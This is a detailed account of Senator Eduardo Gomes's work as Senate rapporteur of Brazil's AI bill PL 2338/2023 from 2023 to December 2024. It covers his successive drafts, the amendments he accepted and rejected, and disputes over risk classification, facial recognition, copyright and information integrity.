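# Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur of Brazil's AI bill in the Senate

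## The bill, the committee and Gomes's first draft, August 2023 to May 2024

Eduardo Gomes is a Brazilian senator for the northern state of Tocantins. He belongs to former president Jair Bolsonaro's Liberal Party, which opposes President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. From August 2023 to December 2024 he was the Senate's rapporteur for PL 2338/2023, a general bill on the use of artificial intelligence ("PL" here stands for *projeto de lei*, or "bill", not for the party). A rapporteur studies a bill, accepts or rejects amendments and proposes the text for the vote, so Gomes wrote, and several times rewrote, the text the Senate finally passed.

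Gomes already had a reputation as a conciliator when he became rapporteur. Under Bolsonaro he had been the government's leader in Congress, who gathers votes for the president's bills. When he presented his first draft in April 2024, much of the praise came from Lula's side. The Communist deputy Orlando Silva told the meeting that Gomes was one of those people who can tie a knot in a drop of water while wearing boxing gloves. Alexandre Padilha, Lula's minister for relations with Congress, took Gomes's old post as a sign that AI did not divide government from opposition. Both remarks are in Senado Federal's *Ata da 15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), the minutes and transcript of that day. They are weak evidence of Gomes's skill, since both men were speaking in front of him and wanted his bill passed, but better evidence that the government was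 content to let an opposition senator write the draft.

### How the bill reached him

In September 2021 the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed PL 21/2020, a bill by deputy Eduardo Bismarck that set out foundations, principles and guidelines for AI but few enforceable duties. The Senate did not vote on it. Instead, Rodrigo Pacheco, then its president, appointed a commission of jurists in 2022 to draft a replacement. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur.

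Gomes later described the commission's work in a report printed in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 18ª Reunião* (2024). Between 30 March and 7 December 2022 the jurists held twelve hearings with 54 speakers, collected 103 written submissions and produced more than nine hundred pages, ending in a draft law. On 3 May 2023 Pacheco filed PL 2338/2023, a bill that drew largely on that draft.

On 15 August 2023 the Senate created the Temporary Internal Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Brazil (CTIA) to examine the bill together with the other pending AI bills. The committee had thirteen full members and an initial term of up to 120 days. Two days later the members elected Carlos Viana as chair and Marcos Pontes as vice-chair, and Viana named Gomes rapporteur. Pontes, a former astronaut, had been Bolsonaro's science minister and belongs to Gomes's party. On 28 November 2023 he submitted a complete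 replacement for the bill, which is the first amendment on its official file, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023).

Before drafting anything, Gomes and the committee heard 83 speakers between 17 October and 1 November 2023. The number of hearings differs between sources. The official file lists ten in that period, Gomes's report gives the number of sessions as fourteen, and in April 2024 he spoke of more than 140 public hearings. The last figure cannot be right, even for the CTIA and the jurists together, and is much closer to the number of people the two bodies heard.

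### What a rapporteur can do

Senators send their amendments to the rapporteur, who recommends accepting each one in full, accepting it in part or rejecting it. He may also propose a substitute text, which replaces the whole bill and includes the amendments he has accepted. His report is not binding until the committee approves it. The bill then goes to the Senate plenary, and then to the Chamber for review under article 65 of the Constitution. If the deputies change it, it returns to the Senate, which decides on the changes before the president signs or vetoes the bill.

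Choosing PL 2338/2023 gave senators the last word on any changes, because the bill began in the Senate. PL 21/2020 began in the Chamber, so a Senate rewrite of it would have gone back to the deputies for a final decision.

### The design he inherited

Pacheco's bill, like the European Union's AI Act, regulates uses of AI according to the harm they might do. Before releasing a system, its supplier must make a preliminary assessment of its risk level. The bill prohibits excessive-risk systems. It allows high-risk systems on extra conditions, including an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of the system's effects on people's rights and of the measures taken to limit harm. Article 17 of Pacheco's version listed the high-risk uses, beginning with safety devices in critical infrastructure.

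People affected by an AI system have the right to contest its decisions and request a review, to obtain human intervention, and to be treated fairly, without unlawful discrimination. Suppliers and operators have the corresponding duties. Their liability for damage is strict for high-risk and excessive-risk systems, meaning that the victim need not prove fault. For all other systems, the law presumes fault, and the supplier or operator has to disprove it. A public authority, to be designated by the executive branch, oversees these rules.

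### The text of 24 April 2024

Gomes presented his draft to the CTIA on 24 April 2024, at a meeting that lasted about an hour. He called it a preliminary text and stressed that it was not a formal report, so the committee had nothing to vote on yet. The plan was to publish a provisional version, invite criticism until 8 or 9 May, and only then start the regular timetable. He joked with Bismarck that they should find a drawer for the points already agreed, because the disagreements would need all their energy.

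Gomes said he wanted a text of "minimum consensus" that both protected rights and encouraged innovation. He described it as a synthesis of the Chamber's bill and Pacheco's, and as a blend of the British approach, President Biden's executive order, the European regulation and others. Those models conflict, and his speech did not explain how to choose between them. The draft uses European risk levels, but its reliance on existing regulators is closer to the British approach. Gomes told the committee that protecting citizens' rights was urgent but regulating AI was not, although some people claimed it was.

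He also used the phrase *lei viva*, or "living law", several times. He argued that technology changes faster than parliaments legislate, and that Congress would have to learn to write laws that stay current without leaving people unsure of their rights and duties.

The draft came closest to this idea in its treatment of high-risk systems. Gomes replaced Pacheco's fixed list with criteria in article 15, such as the number of people affected and a system's geographical reach, which regulators would use to decide which systems were high-risk. Regulators could then revise a classification without a new act of Congress, but readers could not tell for certain from the statute which systems carried the heavier duties.

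Gomes proposed what he called a hybrid arrangement for supervision. The Central Bank would continue to regulate AI in finance, and the agencies Anvisa and Anatel would do the same in health and telecoms. The National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA) would link these regulators in a network under a coordinating authority. The draft left the executive to name that authority, but Gomes said he viewed favourably the government's request that it be the data protection authority (ANPD), provided that the ANPD was restructured and strengthened. He thought the country could not afford to create a new agency.

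The bans grew longer and more detailed. Among the prohibited systems were those that manipulate people subliminally into harming themselves or others, those that facilitate the production of child sexual abuse material, and those that score a person's character or past conduct to predict crime. Two of the prohibitions came with large openings:

- Article 14 banned live biometric identification in public places, in practice mostly facial recognition, and then allowed it for criminal investigations with a judge's authorisation, for finding victims and missing people, for pursuing offenders caught in the act where the maximum sentence exceeds two years, and for recapturing fugitives and carrying out warrants and other court orders.
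- Article 13 banned autonomous weapons only where they lacked meaningful human control, had unpredictable or indiscriminate effects, or broke international humanitarian law. Several paragraphs on how to operate the permitted ones followed.

Other changes reduced the obligations on developers. Gomes said he had accepted requests from various sectors to exempt free and open software and systems still being researched in a controlled environment, unless they were high-risk. Small and medium-sized firms would get a simplified regime. He also added a chapter on public investment in research and education, for which he thanked the National Confederation of Industry and Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups.

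Gomes also added a chapter on generative AI, with duties meant to curb fake news, hate and violence. He tied these to "information integrity", the disputed idea that AI systems should protect the reliability, accuracy and consistency of information. He strengthened the provisions for artists, composers and journalists because he found the earlier proposals too timid. Music, film, publishing and press bodies had asked senators for this two weeks earlier, in a letter that Pro-Música Brasil (2024) published.

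Gomes told the meeting that he had preserved the rights and guarantees in Pacheco's bill, but this was only partly true. The consumer institute Idec (2024) pointed out that he had deleted article 12, on non-discrimination and the correction of bias, and left a brief mention in article 8. The data protection authority, ANPD, noted in *PL 2338* (2024) that people could still contest a decision but no longer had an express right to request its review, and that "human supervision" had replaced human intervention or review. A right to review lets a person who is refused a benefit have somebody look at the case again, whereas an operator organises supervision for the system as a whole. The agency asked Gomes to restore the original wording.

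### The replies

The sharpest objections concerned facial recognition. In a joint submission of 9 May with criminal justice and human rights groups, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) asked Gomes to delete every exception in article 14. Its central argument was that even when a judge authorises the search for one suspect, the cameras scan the face of everyone who walks past. The groups added that such systems make more errors with Black people, especially Black women, and noted that the state of Sergipe had shut its system down after a wrongful arrest. They said Gomes had weakened Pacheco's bill by removing its requirement of a specific federal law and by widening the list of permitted uses. Idec agreed and wanted to keep only the article's opening sentence, which contained the ban.

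Both submissions also asked for an unconditional ban on autonomous weapons. Coalizão Direitos na Rede saw a contradiction in the draft, which excluded national defence from its scope but still included rules on operating such weapons. Those rules made little sense unless somebody meant to use the weapons outside defence, and the groups feared their use in domestic policing.

The respondents split differently over high-risk systems. Coalizão Direitos na Rede accepted Gomes's criteria but also wanted to restore part of the old list, so that some uses would be high-risk from the day the law passed. Idec asked him to add credit scoring, citing the credit bureau Serasa Experian, which used the first three digits of a person's postcode in its scoring. Those digits showed an 83% correlation with where non-white people live. Business associations preferred the draft as it stood. In Fórum Empresarial's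 *Marco Regulatório da IA* (2024), dated 3 May, 24 of them counted the flexible criteria among the draft's considerable advances.

ITS Rio, a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, urged Gomes to abandon grading risk in advance and let each sector's regulators grade uses on evidence. Its *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024), finished on 8 May, also proposed rebuilding the text around competitiveness, risk control and innovation. ITS Rio counted more than twenty obligations even for systems outside the two upper risk levels, a burden that large companies can absorb more easily than start-ups. It also thought the draft's support for innovation was thin, and wanted the text to require regulators to authorise sandboxes, supervised test environments for new products, rather than just allow them to.

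On liability, industry and consumer groups drew opposite conclusions from the Civil Code and the Consumer Defence Code, which already provide for strict liability in some cases. Fórum Empresarial argued that a new regime was therefore unnecessary and would deter investment. Idec argued that the draft fell below existing law. It asked for strict and joint liability for every AI system, because a victim cannot see inside an opaque system or work out which firm in the chain was at fault. Its best argument, a narrow one, was that a rule of presumed fault for public bodies' lower-risk systems would be unconstitutional, because Article 37 of the Constitution already makes those bodies strictly liable.

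The associations also wanted all authorities within the SIA to have equal standing, and asked Gomes to delete the articles on the coordinating authority's powers. The ANPD wanted a coordinator whose directors had fixed terms and which was not subordinate to any other body, and offered to take the role itself.

Nearly everybody complained about the time allowed. Gomes had given the public two weeks to review a text that, by the associations' count, had grown from about forty articles to seventy. The associations understood that the committee meant to vote in May so that the president could sign the law during the G20 summit Brazil was to host in November. ITS Rio also complained that the Senate never told people which of their comments it had accepted or why, whereas the Central Bank answers those who take part in its consultations. Gomes replied in the June report that Congress was not running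 a popular consultation. He wrote that it receives contributions, analyses them and decides through elected representatives, and that casting doubt on this system weakens it.

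## The June and July 2024 reports and the postponed committee vote

Gomes read his first formal report to the CTIA on 18 June 2024. Carlos Viana, the committee's chair, said they had been trying to present it for about three weeks while new objections kept arriving. Gomes warned the senators that he disagreed with parts of the text, since some points were still under negotiation and had gone too far or needed to be pulled back. According to the transcript of the meeting, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), he still called the report partial when he finished reading it. A later committee agenda, Senado Federal's *Pauta da 22ª Reunião* (2024), reprints the report with the supplementary vote that followed in July.

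### The report of 18 June

Gomes observed that most AI is already ordinary. Spelling checkers, antivirus programs, spam filters and computer opponents in video games carry little risk and, in his view, need no specific rules. He worried about systems whose results strongly affect individuals or public debate, such as those that select students, decide on welfare benefits, recommend content on large platforms or produce realistic fake video. He concluded that obligations should grow with risk, an approach he called asymmetric regulation.

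He also refused to limit AI by law to assisting human decisions, which an amendment to an older bill had proposed. He pointed out that a digital camera sets the exposure for people who don't know how to, and that electrical protection systems have to act faster than a person can react.

The largest change since April was in how high-risk systems were identified. The April draft had left this to regulators, who would apply a set of criteria. Gomes put a list of thirteen uses back into the bill (article 14) and kept the criteria in article 15 so that regulators could add more. This was close to what Coalizão Direitos na Rede had asked for in May, but he narrowed almost every entry so that no whole sector would fall under the heavier rules. Medical AI, for example, counted as high-risk only where it posed a relevant risk to people's physical and mental integrity.

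Several other changes answered the May submissions:

- People affected by high-risk systems, or by systems with relevant legal effects, regained an express right to request a review of a decision, as the ANPD had wanted. A right to the correction of discriminatory bias also returned.
- Gomes dropped the special liability regime and referred victims to the Civil Code and the Consumer Defence Code, which was the position of the business associations. In exchange, judges would have to reverse the burden of proof when the victim was in a weak position or when the system's workings made proof too costly.
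- Regulators now had to promote and authorise sandboxes, as ITS Rio had proposed.
- Free and open software lost its April exemption. It would get a simplified regime instead, which did not cover high-risk systems or general-purpose and generative models.

Gomes described the new ban on autonomous weapons as total, with no flexibility. Article 13 made no exceptions to the ban, but article 1 still excluded systems developed and used solely for national defence, so the ban would bind the police and private companies but not the armed forces. On facial recognition, Gomes made almost no concessions to the rights groups. He kept all four exceptions from April, and when Senator Fabiano Contarato proposed tighter limits, he added only a reference to the data protection law.

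### The ANPD and the sector regulators

In April Gomes had let the executive choose the coordinator of the SIA, but the June text named the ANPD. He justified the choice by saying that many sectors use AI intensively but have no regulator of their own. In those sectors the ANPD would have full power to make rules, inspect and punish. It would also issue binding rules for everyone on a few subjects, including impact assessments, the certification of high-risk systems and the reporting of serious incidents.

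Everywhere else, the sector regulators kept the main authority. Under article 16, their decisions on technical aspects of AI in their own markets would prevail, and they could list what was and was not high-risk there. They could also simplify impact assessments and relax some governance duties, within the ANPD's general rules. The ANPD could make non-binding comments on their draft rules. A federal mediation chamber would settle disputes.

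So the ANPD got the title it had asked for, and the business associations got much of the equal standing they wanted for the other authorities. But the text left at least one point unclear, which was who could fine a bank over a credit model. Article 46 gave sector regulators the power to punish, while article 50, which set fines of up to 50 million reais per infringement or 2% of a group's revenue in Brazil, mentioned only penalties applied by the "competent authority", meaning the ANPD.

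### Copyright

The copyright section, articles 60 to 65, required developers to disclose which protected works they had used in training. Research institutions, news organisations, museums, archives, libraries and educational bodies could mine texts and data without permission if they had lawful access, had no commercial aim, used no more than they needed and did not compete with the normal exploitation of the works. Gomes denied this exception to institutions controlled by or affiliated with a for-profit AI company. In all other cases, rights holders could forbid the use of their works.

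An AI company would commit a competition offence if it punished them for doing so, for instance by treating them worse on another of its services. This matters to newspapers and record labels that depend on a search engine or video platform whose owner also trains models.

The provisions on payment were weaker than they looked, because Gomes put them in a sandbox, which the bill defines as a set of special conditions for a limited time. Artists would therefore have had a permanent right to refuse the use of their works, but much less certainty of being paid. Within the sandbox, rights holders and companies would negotiate freely, and the payment would reflect the company's economic power, how much it had used the works and how far its outputs competed with them. Payment would be due only for commercial systems, and foreign rights holders living abroad would benefit only if their country protected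 Brazilians equally.

### The first 55 amendments

Gomes accepted 16 of the 55 amendments to PL 2338/2023 in full, accepted 13 in part, and rejected 25. The remaining amendment had been withdrawn by its author.

Gomes kept the structure of the bill, rejecting amendments that would have loosened or tightened it. He refused Izalci Lucas's proposals to confine the whole law to high-risk systems and to delete the list of those systems. In keeping with his April idea of a "living law", he also refused an amendment by Viana, the chair, that would have stopped regulators from updating the list. Alessandro Vieira wanted every operator to shut down a high-risk system whose risks it could not substantially reduce, but Gomes kept that duty only for public bodies and companies running public services.

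Gomes did accept Vieira's proposals to ban the development of excessive-risk systems as well as their use, and to make public participation in algorithmic impact assessments the rule rather than something to do "whenever possible". But article 28 weakened the second change by making participation depend on the risk and the size of the organisation, and by letting the authorities waive it.

Gomes's rulings on credit scoring contradict one another. Viana had asked him to take systems that assess people's borrowing capacity off the high-risk list. Gomes replied that these systems undeniably have important consequences for people and must stay high-risk. Yet article 14 of his text did not list them, and he rejected Vieira's amendment to add them. They appeared only in article 15, among the criteria for adding new uses.

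### Why senators wanted more hearings

By the time Gomes read the report, senators had submitted dozens more amendments. Marcos Pontes, the committee's vice-chair, gave the best reason for delay. He had presided over most of the 2023 hearings, where witnesses discussed Pacheco's original bill, but the text now before the committee was substantially different. It would also go straight from the CTIA to the plenary, with no other committee to correct it.

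Pontes added that technology companies can easily move abroad and that Brazil gained nothing by hurrying. He recalled that when he drove a dangerous stretch of the BR-101 highway in night fog, he used to let a bus overtake him and then follow it, because its driver knew the road. Brazil, he argued, could likewise watch other countries regulate, copy what worked and avoid what failed. Laércio Oliveira, who had submitted nearly thirty amendments, wanted the hearings held before Gomes even read the report.

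Viana said that groups that had spoken at the earlier hearings had already produced some forty amendments, and he asked why they were now bringing forty or fifty more. The committee's term would end in August, and he wanted a vote before the July recess. Contarato agreed and noted that the Senate had already extended the committee twice.

Both sides praised Gomes. Jaques Wagner, the government's leader in the Senate, called him a person who listens, processes and tries to build syntheses between those who want no regulation and those who would regulate until nobody could do anything. Wagner also had a practical motive, because he feared that if this bill stalled, a much thinner one would prevail, probably the Chamber's. Marcos Rogério, a senator from Gomes's own party who had submitted several requests, said he liked the rapporteur because he had not fallen in love with his report. Marcos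 Rogério was pleased that the text remained open, whereas Wagner was praising Gomes's ability to finish a compromise.

Gomes accepted the delay but complained about it. He said gas-lighting companies had once campaigned against electricity with a cartoon of people being electrocuted and thrown off a pole, and he compared this with the early alarm about Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. He didn't mind late suggestions from people who had missed the debate, but he found it strange that those who had attended everything were now asking so pointedly for postponements. He said the process was a 400-metre hurdles race and that nobody should put all the hurdles in the last ten metres.

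From then on he wanted every company and association to attach its name to its proposals. He said those who wanted no regulation should admit it, and that the world would notice when Brazil hosted the G20 and the COP climate conference. Contarato then requested a collective review, a pause that allows all members to study a report, and Viana granted it. The committee also approved Pontes's request for five hearings, on risk classification, governance, self-regulation, supervision and innovation. Pontes's proposed guests included Google, the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

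### The supplementary vote of 4 July

The committee held hearings on 1, 2 and 3 July. Gomes's supplementary vote followed on 4 July, so he had at most a day to use the last witnesses' testimony. Of the 74 new amendments, he accepted five in full and seven in part. He rejected the rest, except for one that its author had withdrawn.

The refusals covered the points on which the amendments pressed hardest:

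- **Impact assessments.** Several amendments dealt with public participation in the assessments, their publication and the hiring of outside experts. Gomes answered that regulation based on risk must come with some public scrutiny, and that the text already protected trade secrets.
- **Civil liability.** Pontes and Oliveira each proposed changes to the liability rules. Gomes replied that the special regime in the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law, would continue to apply without a mention in the bill. He noted that the reform of the Civil Code and the Supreme Court were both already dealing with the question.
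- **Copyright.** He rejected all eight amendments that sought to delete, change or add to the copyright provisions, and defended the rights of the creative industry as an incentive to responsible innovation.

He also turned down every exception for a named industry, because a general law should leave such details to the sector regulators.

His concessions seemed more technical. He added trade and industrial secrets to the foundations of the law and allowed self-regulatory bodies to adopt internationally recognised standards and certifications. He also cut the time that developers of general-purpose models had to keep technical documentation from ten years to five.

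Other concessions went further. The June text classed as high-risk all large-scale automated systems that recommend or distribute content to maximise engagement. The later text did so only when they could pose relevant risks to the nineteen foundations in article 2, which range from freedom of expression and information integrity to Brazil's competitiveness abroad. A regulator could have found a risk to at least one of these in almost any large platform, though the platform could have contested every finding.

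Gomes presented the removal of credit scoring from the high-risk list as one of several drafting corrections, though it was a loss for consumers. He wrote that he had already accepted Viana's request in June but had failed to adjust article 15 to match. This explanation is hard to accept, since in his June reasoning he explicitly wrote that such systems should remain high-risk. Idec had argued in May for adding them to the list.

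Similarly, Gomes deleted biometric identification from article 15 as a "material error", saying that article 14 already covered it. But article 14 covered only biometric systems that recognise emotions, while the deleted entry had covered biometric identification in general.

The bans also changed. The June text prohibited techniques that had the aim or the effect of manipulating people in ways that caused, or were likely to cause, harm. The July version covered only systems with that purpose and dropped the words about likely harm. This would have given a better defence to a developer whose product manipulated people unintentionally. However, the July version placed a new duty on developers, who had to take measures to stop others from using their systems for prohibited purposes. Gomes renumbered the paragraphs of the same article, but the safeguards on facial recognition still referred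 to an item VII that no longer existed.

### "Fake news" and the missed deadline

That day Gomes argued that the AI bill was not the "fake news" bill, a separate and bitterly disputed proposal to regulate social media platforms. He also said having no law was the worst regulation, and that parties who reopened settled points were stalling.

The drafting history supports him on the first point, but not completely. An earlier version of his June report, Gomes's *Parecer* (2024), ruled on only six amendments and announced rules on fake news and the promotion of violence. He had removed that language by 18 June, when Viana assured the committee that the report stayed well away from the subject. In the reasoning, Gomes replaced it with "information integrity", which he defended as an OECD and UNESCO concept that protects free expression. Information integrity was still one of the law's foundations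 in the July text, and under the new wording on recommendation systems it could help determine whether a platform was high-risk. Senators who feared a law on online speech were exaggerating, but their fear had some basis in the text.

His claim about the absence of a law is hard to reconcile with his own report, in which he had written that the Civil Code and the Consumer Defence Code had already proved adequate for AI liability. Without the bill, Brazil would still have had laws that applied to AI, but it would have lacked a right to explanation for many AI decisions, a duty to assess high-risk systems and a coordinating authority.

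The June record supports both Gomes and his critics on the question of stalling. Industry had spoken at length at hearings, and some of the late amendments would have reopened the scope of the whole law. But Pontes was right that most of those hearings had concerned a different text.

The committee did not vote before the recess. Its term had been due to end in August, but on 4 September it was still scheduling witnesses for the hearing on self-regulation that Pontes had requested in June. The five confirmed guests included a lawyer for the CNI, Ronaldo Lemos of ITS Rio and a vice-president of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association in Washington, but nobody from a consumer or digital rights group. Senado Federal's agenda for the hearing contained no text newer than the July one, and Gomes did not present another until November.

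## The concessions that won the committee, November and December 2024

Gomes read his next text to the CTIA on 28 November 2024, almost five months after the July version. That week the news site Brasil de Fato reported that lobbying by technology companies and the CNI, together with resistance on the right, had stopped the committee from voting, and that senators and ministries were still negotiating. According to the Senate's transcript of the meeting, Gomes counted 470 days of work, five extensions of the committee's term and 149 amendments. He complained of a "syndrome of experts in unprecedented subjects", meaning people who took radical positions on things happening for the first time.

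### The text of 28 November

Most of the changes made the bill less demanding for companies. In the most important one, Gomes turned the preliminary assessment of a system's risk level from a duty into a good practice, with incentives for firms that carried it out voluntarily. The duties attached to high-risk systems stayed compulsory, but a supplier that skipped the assessment might never learn that its system was high-risk. A regulator would then probably find out only after something had gone wrong.

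It was unclear how voluntary the screening assessment had become. In an amendment filed in the Senate, a senator pointed out that article 12 made it optional, while article 25 required firms to present it with the algorithmic impact assessment, which remained compulsory for high-risk systems. Read literally, the two articles required only firms that already accepted the high-risk label to show how they had reached it, which defeats the purpose of a screening test. The senator wanted to remove the inconsistency by making the screening assessment optional throughout.

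Gomes made three other concessions:

- **Scale.** Operating on a large scale no longer counted towards making a system high-risk. Gomes accepted Izalci Lucas's amendment 104 on the grounds that developers train most AI systems on large volumes of data. Yet earlier in the same speech he had described the criterion as the scale of a system's use, and a system trained on a great deal of data may have very few users.
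- **Research.** The law would not apply to research, development and testing before a system's release, except for tests in real conditions. The April draft had withheld its research exemption from high-risk systems. Individuals using AI privately, for no economic purpose, were also exempt.
- **Compliance officer.** Firms would no longer have to appoint an *encarregado*, an officer responsible for compliance. Gomes accepted amendments 67, 74, 80 and 99, from Marcos Pontes, Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira, and said companies should keep discretion over their internal structures.

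Gomes had rejected four of these amendments in July: 67, 74 and 80, on the officer, and 104, on scale. He told the committee that he had reconsidered 104 but did not mention that he had rejected the other three.

André Fernandes, who directs a law and technology institute in Recife and belongs to Coalizão Direitos na Rede, told Brasil de Fato that the remaining controls were only "partially sufficient". He said that much had moved out of the high-risk category and much had moved from rules to good practices. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) later opposed leaving the assessment voluntary, arguing that a compulsory one could not hold back experiments because article 1 already exempted research and testing. Only products ready for release would be affected. The assessment would still cost firms something, but the coalition was willing to accept lighter requirements for small and medium-sized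 ones.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Gomes defended the text by citing the Collingridge dilemma. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that while a technology is new, society can still steer it but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Gomes gave a simpler version, in which regulating too early may smother innovation and too late may allow irreparable damage.

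If Collingridge was right, lawmakers should want rules that are easy to revise and produce information early. The open list of high-risk uses fits that advice, but the voluntary assessment does not, because a compulsory one would have made suppliers look for risks while they could still deal with them cheaply.

Gomes also said he was regulating the use of AI rather than the technology itself, around a "resistant core" of guarantees and rights. That fairly describes the high-risk list, which consists of uses, but it fits less well with the duties he placed on developers of general-purpose models, which apply however customers later use the models.

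His third defence was political. He said the consensus he had reached might not be unanimous, and shouldn't be, because when everyone thinks alike it is time to stop and reflect. He now called regulation necessary and beneficial for everyone, whereas in April he had told the same committee that regulating AI was not urgent.

### The changes of 5 December

Viana accepted new amendments until 2 December, and senators filed 49. He scheduled the vote for 3 December but postponed it again that day because opposition and government senators disputed two points in the report. Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado adia mais uma vez votação de regulação* reported that Gomes gave the two sides 48 hours to respond, and that Viana promised a vote on Thursday 5 December with or without agreement.

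Gomes accepted 18 of the 49 amendments in full or in part, compared with 12 of 74 in July. The opposition had won most of what it wanted before the 48 hours began. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 24ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), the agenda for the postponed meeting, already lists the three amendments against the platform clause among those he had accepted at least in part. The list he read two days later added only amendment 157, also from the opposition. Gomes may have adjusted how far he accepted the others, but the delay did not restore the platform clause.

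According to the Senado Federal's transcript of 5 December, Gomes took the AI systems of internet platforms off the high-risk list. He removed risks to information integrity, free expression, the democratic process and political pluralism from article 15, so regulators could no longer cite them as grounds for adding new high-risk uses. He also deleted article 31, which had tied generative AI to information integrity.

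Gomes added two articles near the end of the bill. Article 77 is meant to prevent readings of the law that restrict free expression. It came from amendment 157, apparently the one in which Marcos Rogério (2024) proposed leaving to a specific law any rules on online content that might affect free expression. Article 78 requires the SIA to study periodically whether the law needs updating and to give an opinion. Because the opinion would not bind Congress, this is a modest version of the "living law" Gomes had talked about in April.

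Gomes said that the platform clause was "excessively generic" and that its vagueness could harm important sectors and free expression. He had a point, since the July wording could have covered almost any large platform. But Gomes had written that wording himself, and in June he had narrowed nearly every other entry on the list rather than delete it.

Gomes also rejected a replacement, Amendment 189, which would have kept the high-risk label for large-scale distribution of content by platforms that were open to minors or affected their rights. He answered that article 13 already protected children, citing its ban on AI systems for producing or spreading child sexual abuse material. That ban does not address how video apps choose what to show children. The amendment might not have narrowed the original clause much, though, since most large platforms are open to minors.

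### How much of information integrity survived

Senators gave different accounts of what they had agreed at the meeting. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, said the deal had removed a "somewhat confusing" provision without harming the principle of information integrity. Marcos Rogério told the committee that the principle had been removed. He read the phrase about protecting the "reliability, accuracy and consistency" of information, asked who would have the power to judge these qualities, and said he had kept a "ministry of truth" out of the law.

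Randolfe was right about the wording. The bill still listed the phrase that Marcos Rogério had read out among the foundations of the law, and it still defined information integrity. An Agência Brasil report in Brasil de Fato quoted both passages.

Marcos Rogério was closer to the truth about the practical effect. A foundation helps judges and regulators interpret the other articles, but it doesn't require companies to do anything. The deleted passages had let regulators treat a system as high-risk because of the danger it posed to information integrity (article 15) and had required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before putting a system on the market (article 31). One provision with practical effect may have survived, because Gomes refused an amendment on what he called a similar theme and kept the closing words of article 42, on reporting serious incidents. Fernandes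 described the deal as a further "dehydration" of the text that might prove harmless because the foundation remained, which seems optimistic.

Deleting article 31 also removed more than was needed to settle the dispute. As quoted by Agência Brasil, the article covered foreseeable risks to fundamental rights in general and to the environment.

Humberto Costa, a senator from Lula's Workers' Party (PT), gave the best argument for keeping such a duty. He said the dispute was artificial because the bill dealt with those who produce information, not those who spread it, and that somebody who asks an AI system for an article, and perhaps pays for it, should get something reliable. His argument supports article 31 better than it supports the platform clause, which was about distribution. Marcos Rogério's question about who decides what is true is also a weaker objection to a developer's duty to look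 for foreseeable errors than to a regulator's power over platforms.

### What Gomes refused to give up

Several amendments sought to change the rules for classifying systems by risk. Gomes kept the high-risk list open to additions by regulators. He argued that a closed list would soon be out of date and would hurt Brazilian industry by giving an unfair advantage to companies whose risky uses were not listed. In return, he accepted part of an amendment by Mecias de Jesus that required regulators to justify each addition and be accountable for it.

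Gomes also rejected four amendments that would have limited the duties on general-purpose and generative AI, saying the text already confined those duties to systems with systemic risk. He partly accepted amendments by Alessandro Vieira, so developers of such systems would have to supply technical documentation and clear instructions to help the firms building on them understand how they worked.

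Another group of amendments would have let a company change a system's purpose and keep the same legal role. Gomes rejected them because a new purpose can by itself change the level of risk. A chatbot that recommends films, for instance, poses a greater risk when a hospital uses it to decide which patients to see first.

Gomes was less firm on the algorithmic impact assessment. On 5 December he announced that he had partly accepted ten amendments to remove "excessive" requirements from it, and presented this as a correction to the record. In July he had defended those requirements as the public scrutiny that risk-based regulation must include.

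### Copyright

Gomes adjusted the copyright section but kept it in the bill. He accepted one amendment by Efraim Filho in full and seven others in part, and rejected four. He said the aim was to balance the sectors involved without unduly restricting authors' rights.

Artists had become Gomes's most visible allies. Randolfe read out names from a letter of support whose signatories included Milton Nascimento, Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque and the actress Fernanda Torres. When Senator Rogério Carvalho of the PT mentioned that a singer from Sergipe had phoned to congratulate the rapporteur, Gomes called out that the country musicians were with him too. Costa compared creative work to iron. He said that every industry fights for access to its raw material, and that here the material is information and art, which companies should not be able to use without paying or respecting copyright.

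Marcos Rogério objected to putting these copyright rules in the AI bill, though not to their content. Brazil already has a copyright statute, and when two laws of equal rank conflict, courts may prefer the newer one or the more specific one. He feared that these tests would give different answers, because the AI law would be newer but the copyright statute would be more specific. Creators might then have less certainty than they had been promised. He proposed amending the copyright statute through a separate, urgent bill while the Chamber considered the AI bill. Out of respect for Gomes's position, he did not press his own amendment in the committee.

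The risk he described is real but probably small. On the use of works to train AI, the new law would be both later and more specific, so it would prevail under both tests. Congress could also specify which law prevails. A separate bill would have left artists dependent on a second vote, when senators no longer needed their support to pass the first bill. Some lawyers also disagreed with him about the proper instrument. The Institute of Brazilian Lawyers and the national bar's copyright commission were among those who had asked for copyright rules in this bill in Pro-Música Brasil's April letter.

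### What the government gained and lost

The government's main gain was a bill that could pass. Chico Rodrigues, a senator from the governing bloc, said that Lula's government needed to deliver it and praised how Padilha coordinated the work and demanded results.

The labour concessions gave workers little they could enforce. Congresso em Foco reported that a council for regulatory cooperation and the labour ministry would draw up guidelines to reduce AI's harm to jobs and careers. Public bodies would also promote training. Gomes said that these provisions only guided public policy and left the executive to develop the debate. On 28 November he listed five other labour amendments as partly accepted, but he rejected them a week later.

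Costa wanted a right to human review of algorithmic decisions about workers. He gave the example of app workers who lose their place on the platform and never learn why. In its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), Data Privacy Brasil also complained of setbacks for workers and pointed out that the Constitution promises them protection from automation, but still supported the text of 28 November.

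The copyright section was a clearer success. Randolfe and Costa defended it, and Gomes kept it despite his party colleague's doubts.

The government kept the ANPD as coordinator of the SIA, but with limited reach. Under the revised article 47, the ANPD acts as regulator only where a sector has no authority of its own. Who could fine a bank over a credit model had been left open in June, and the answer now appears to be the Central Bank. Gomes refused to give employers' confederations seats in the SIA because he saw it as a way to coordinate public bodies, not to represent economic sectors. He admitted that the ANPD would need investment and restructuring to do its new work.

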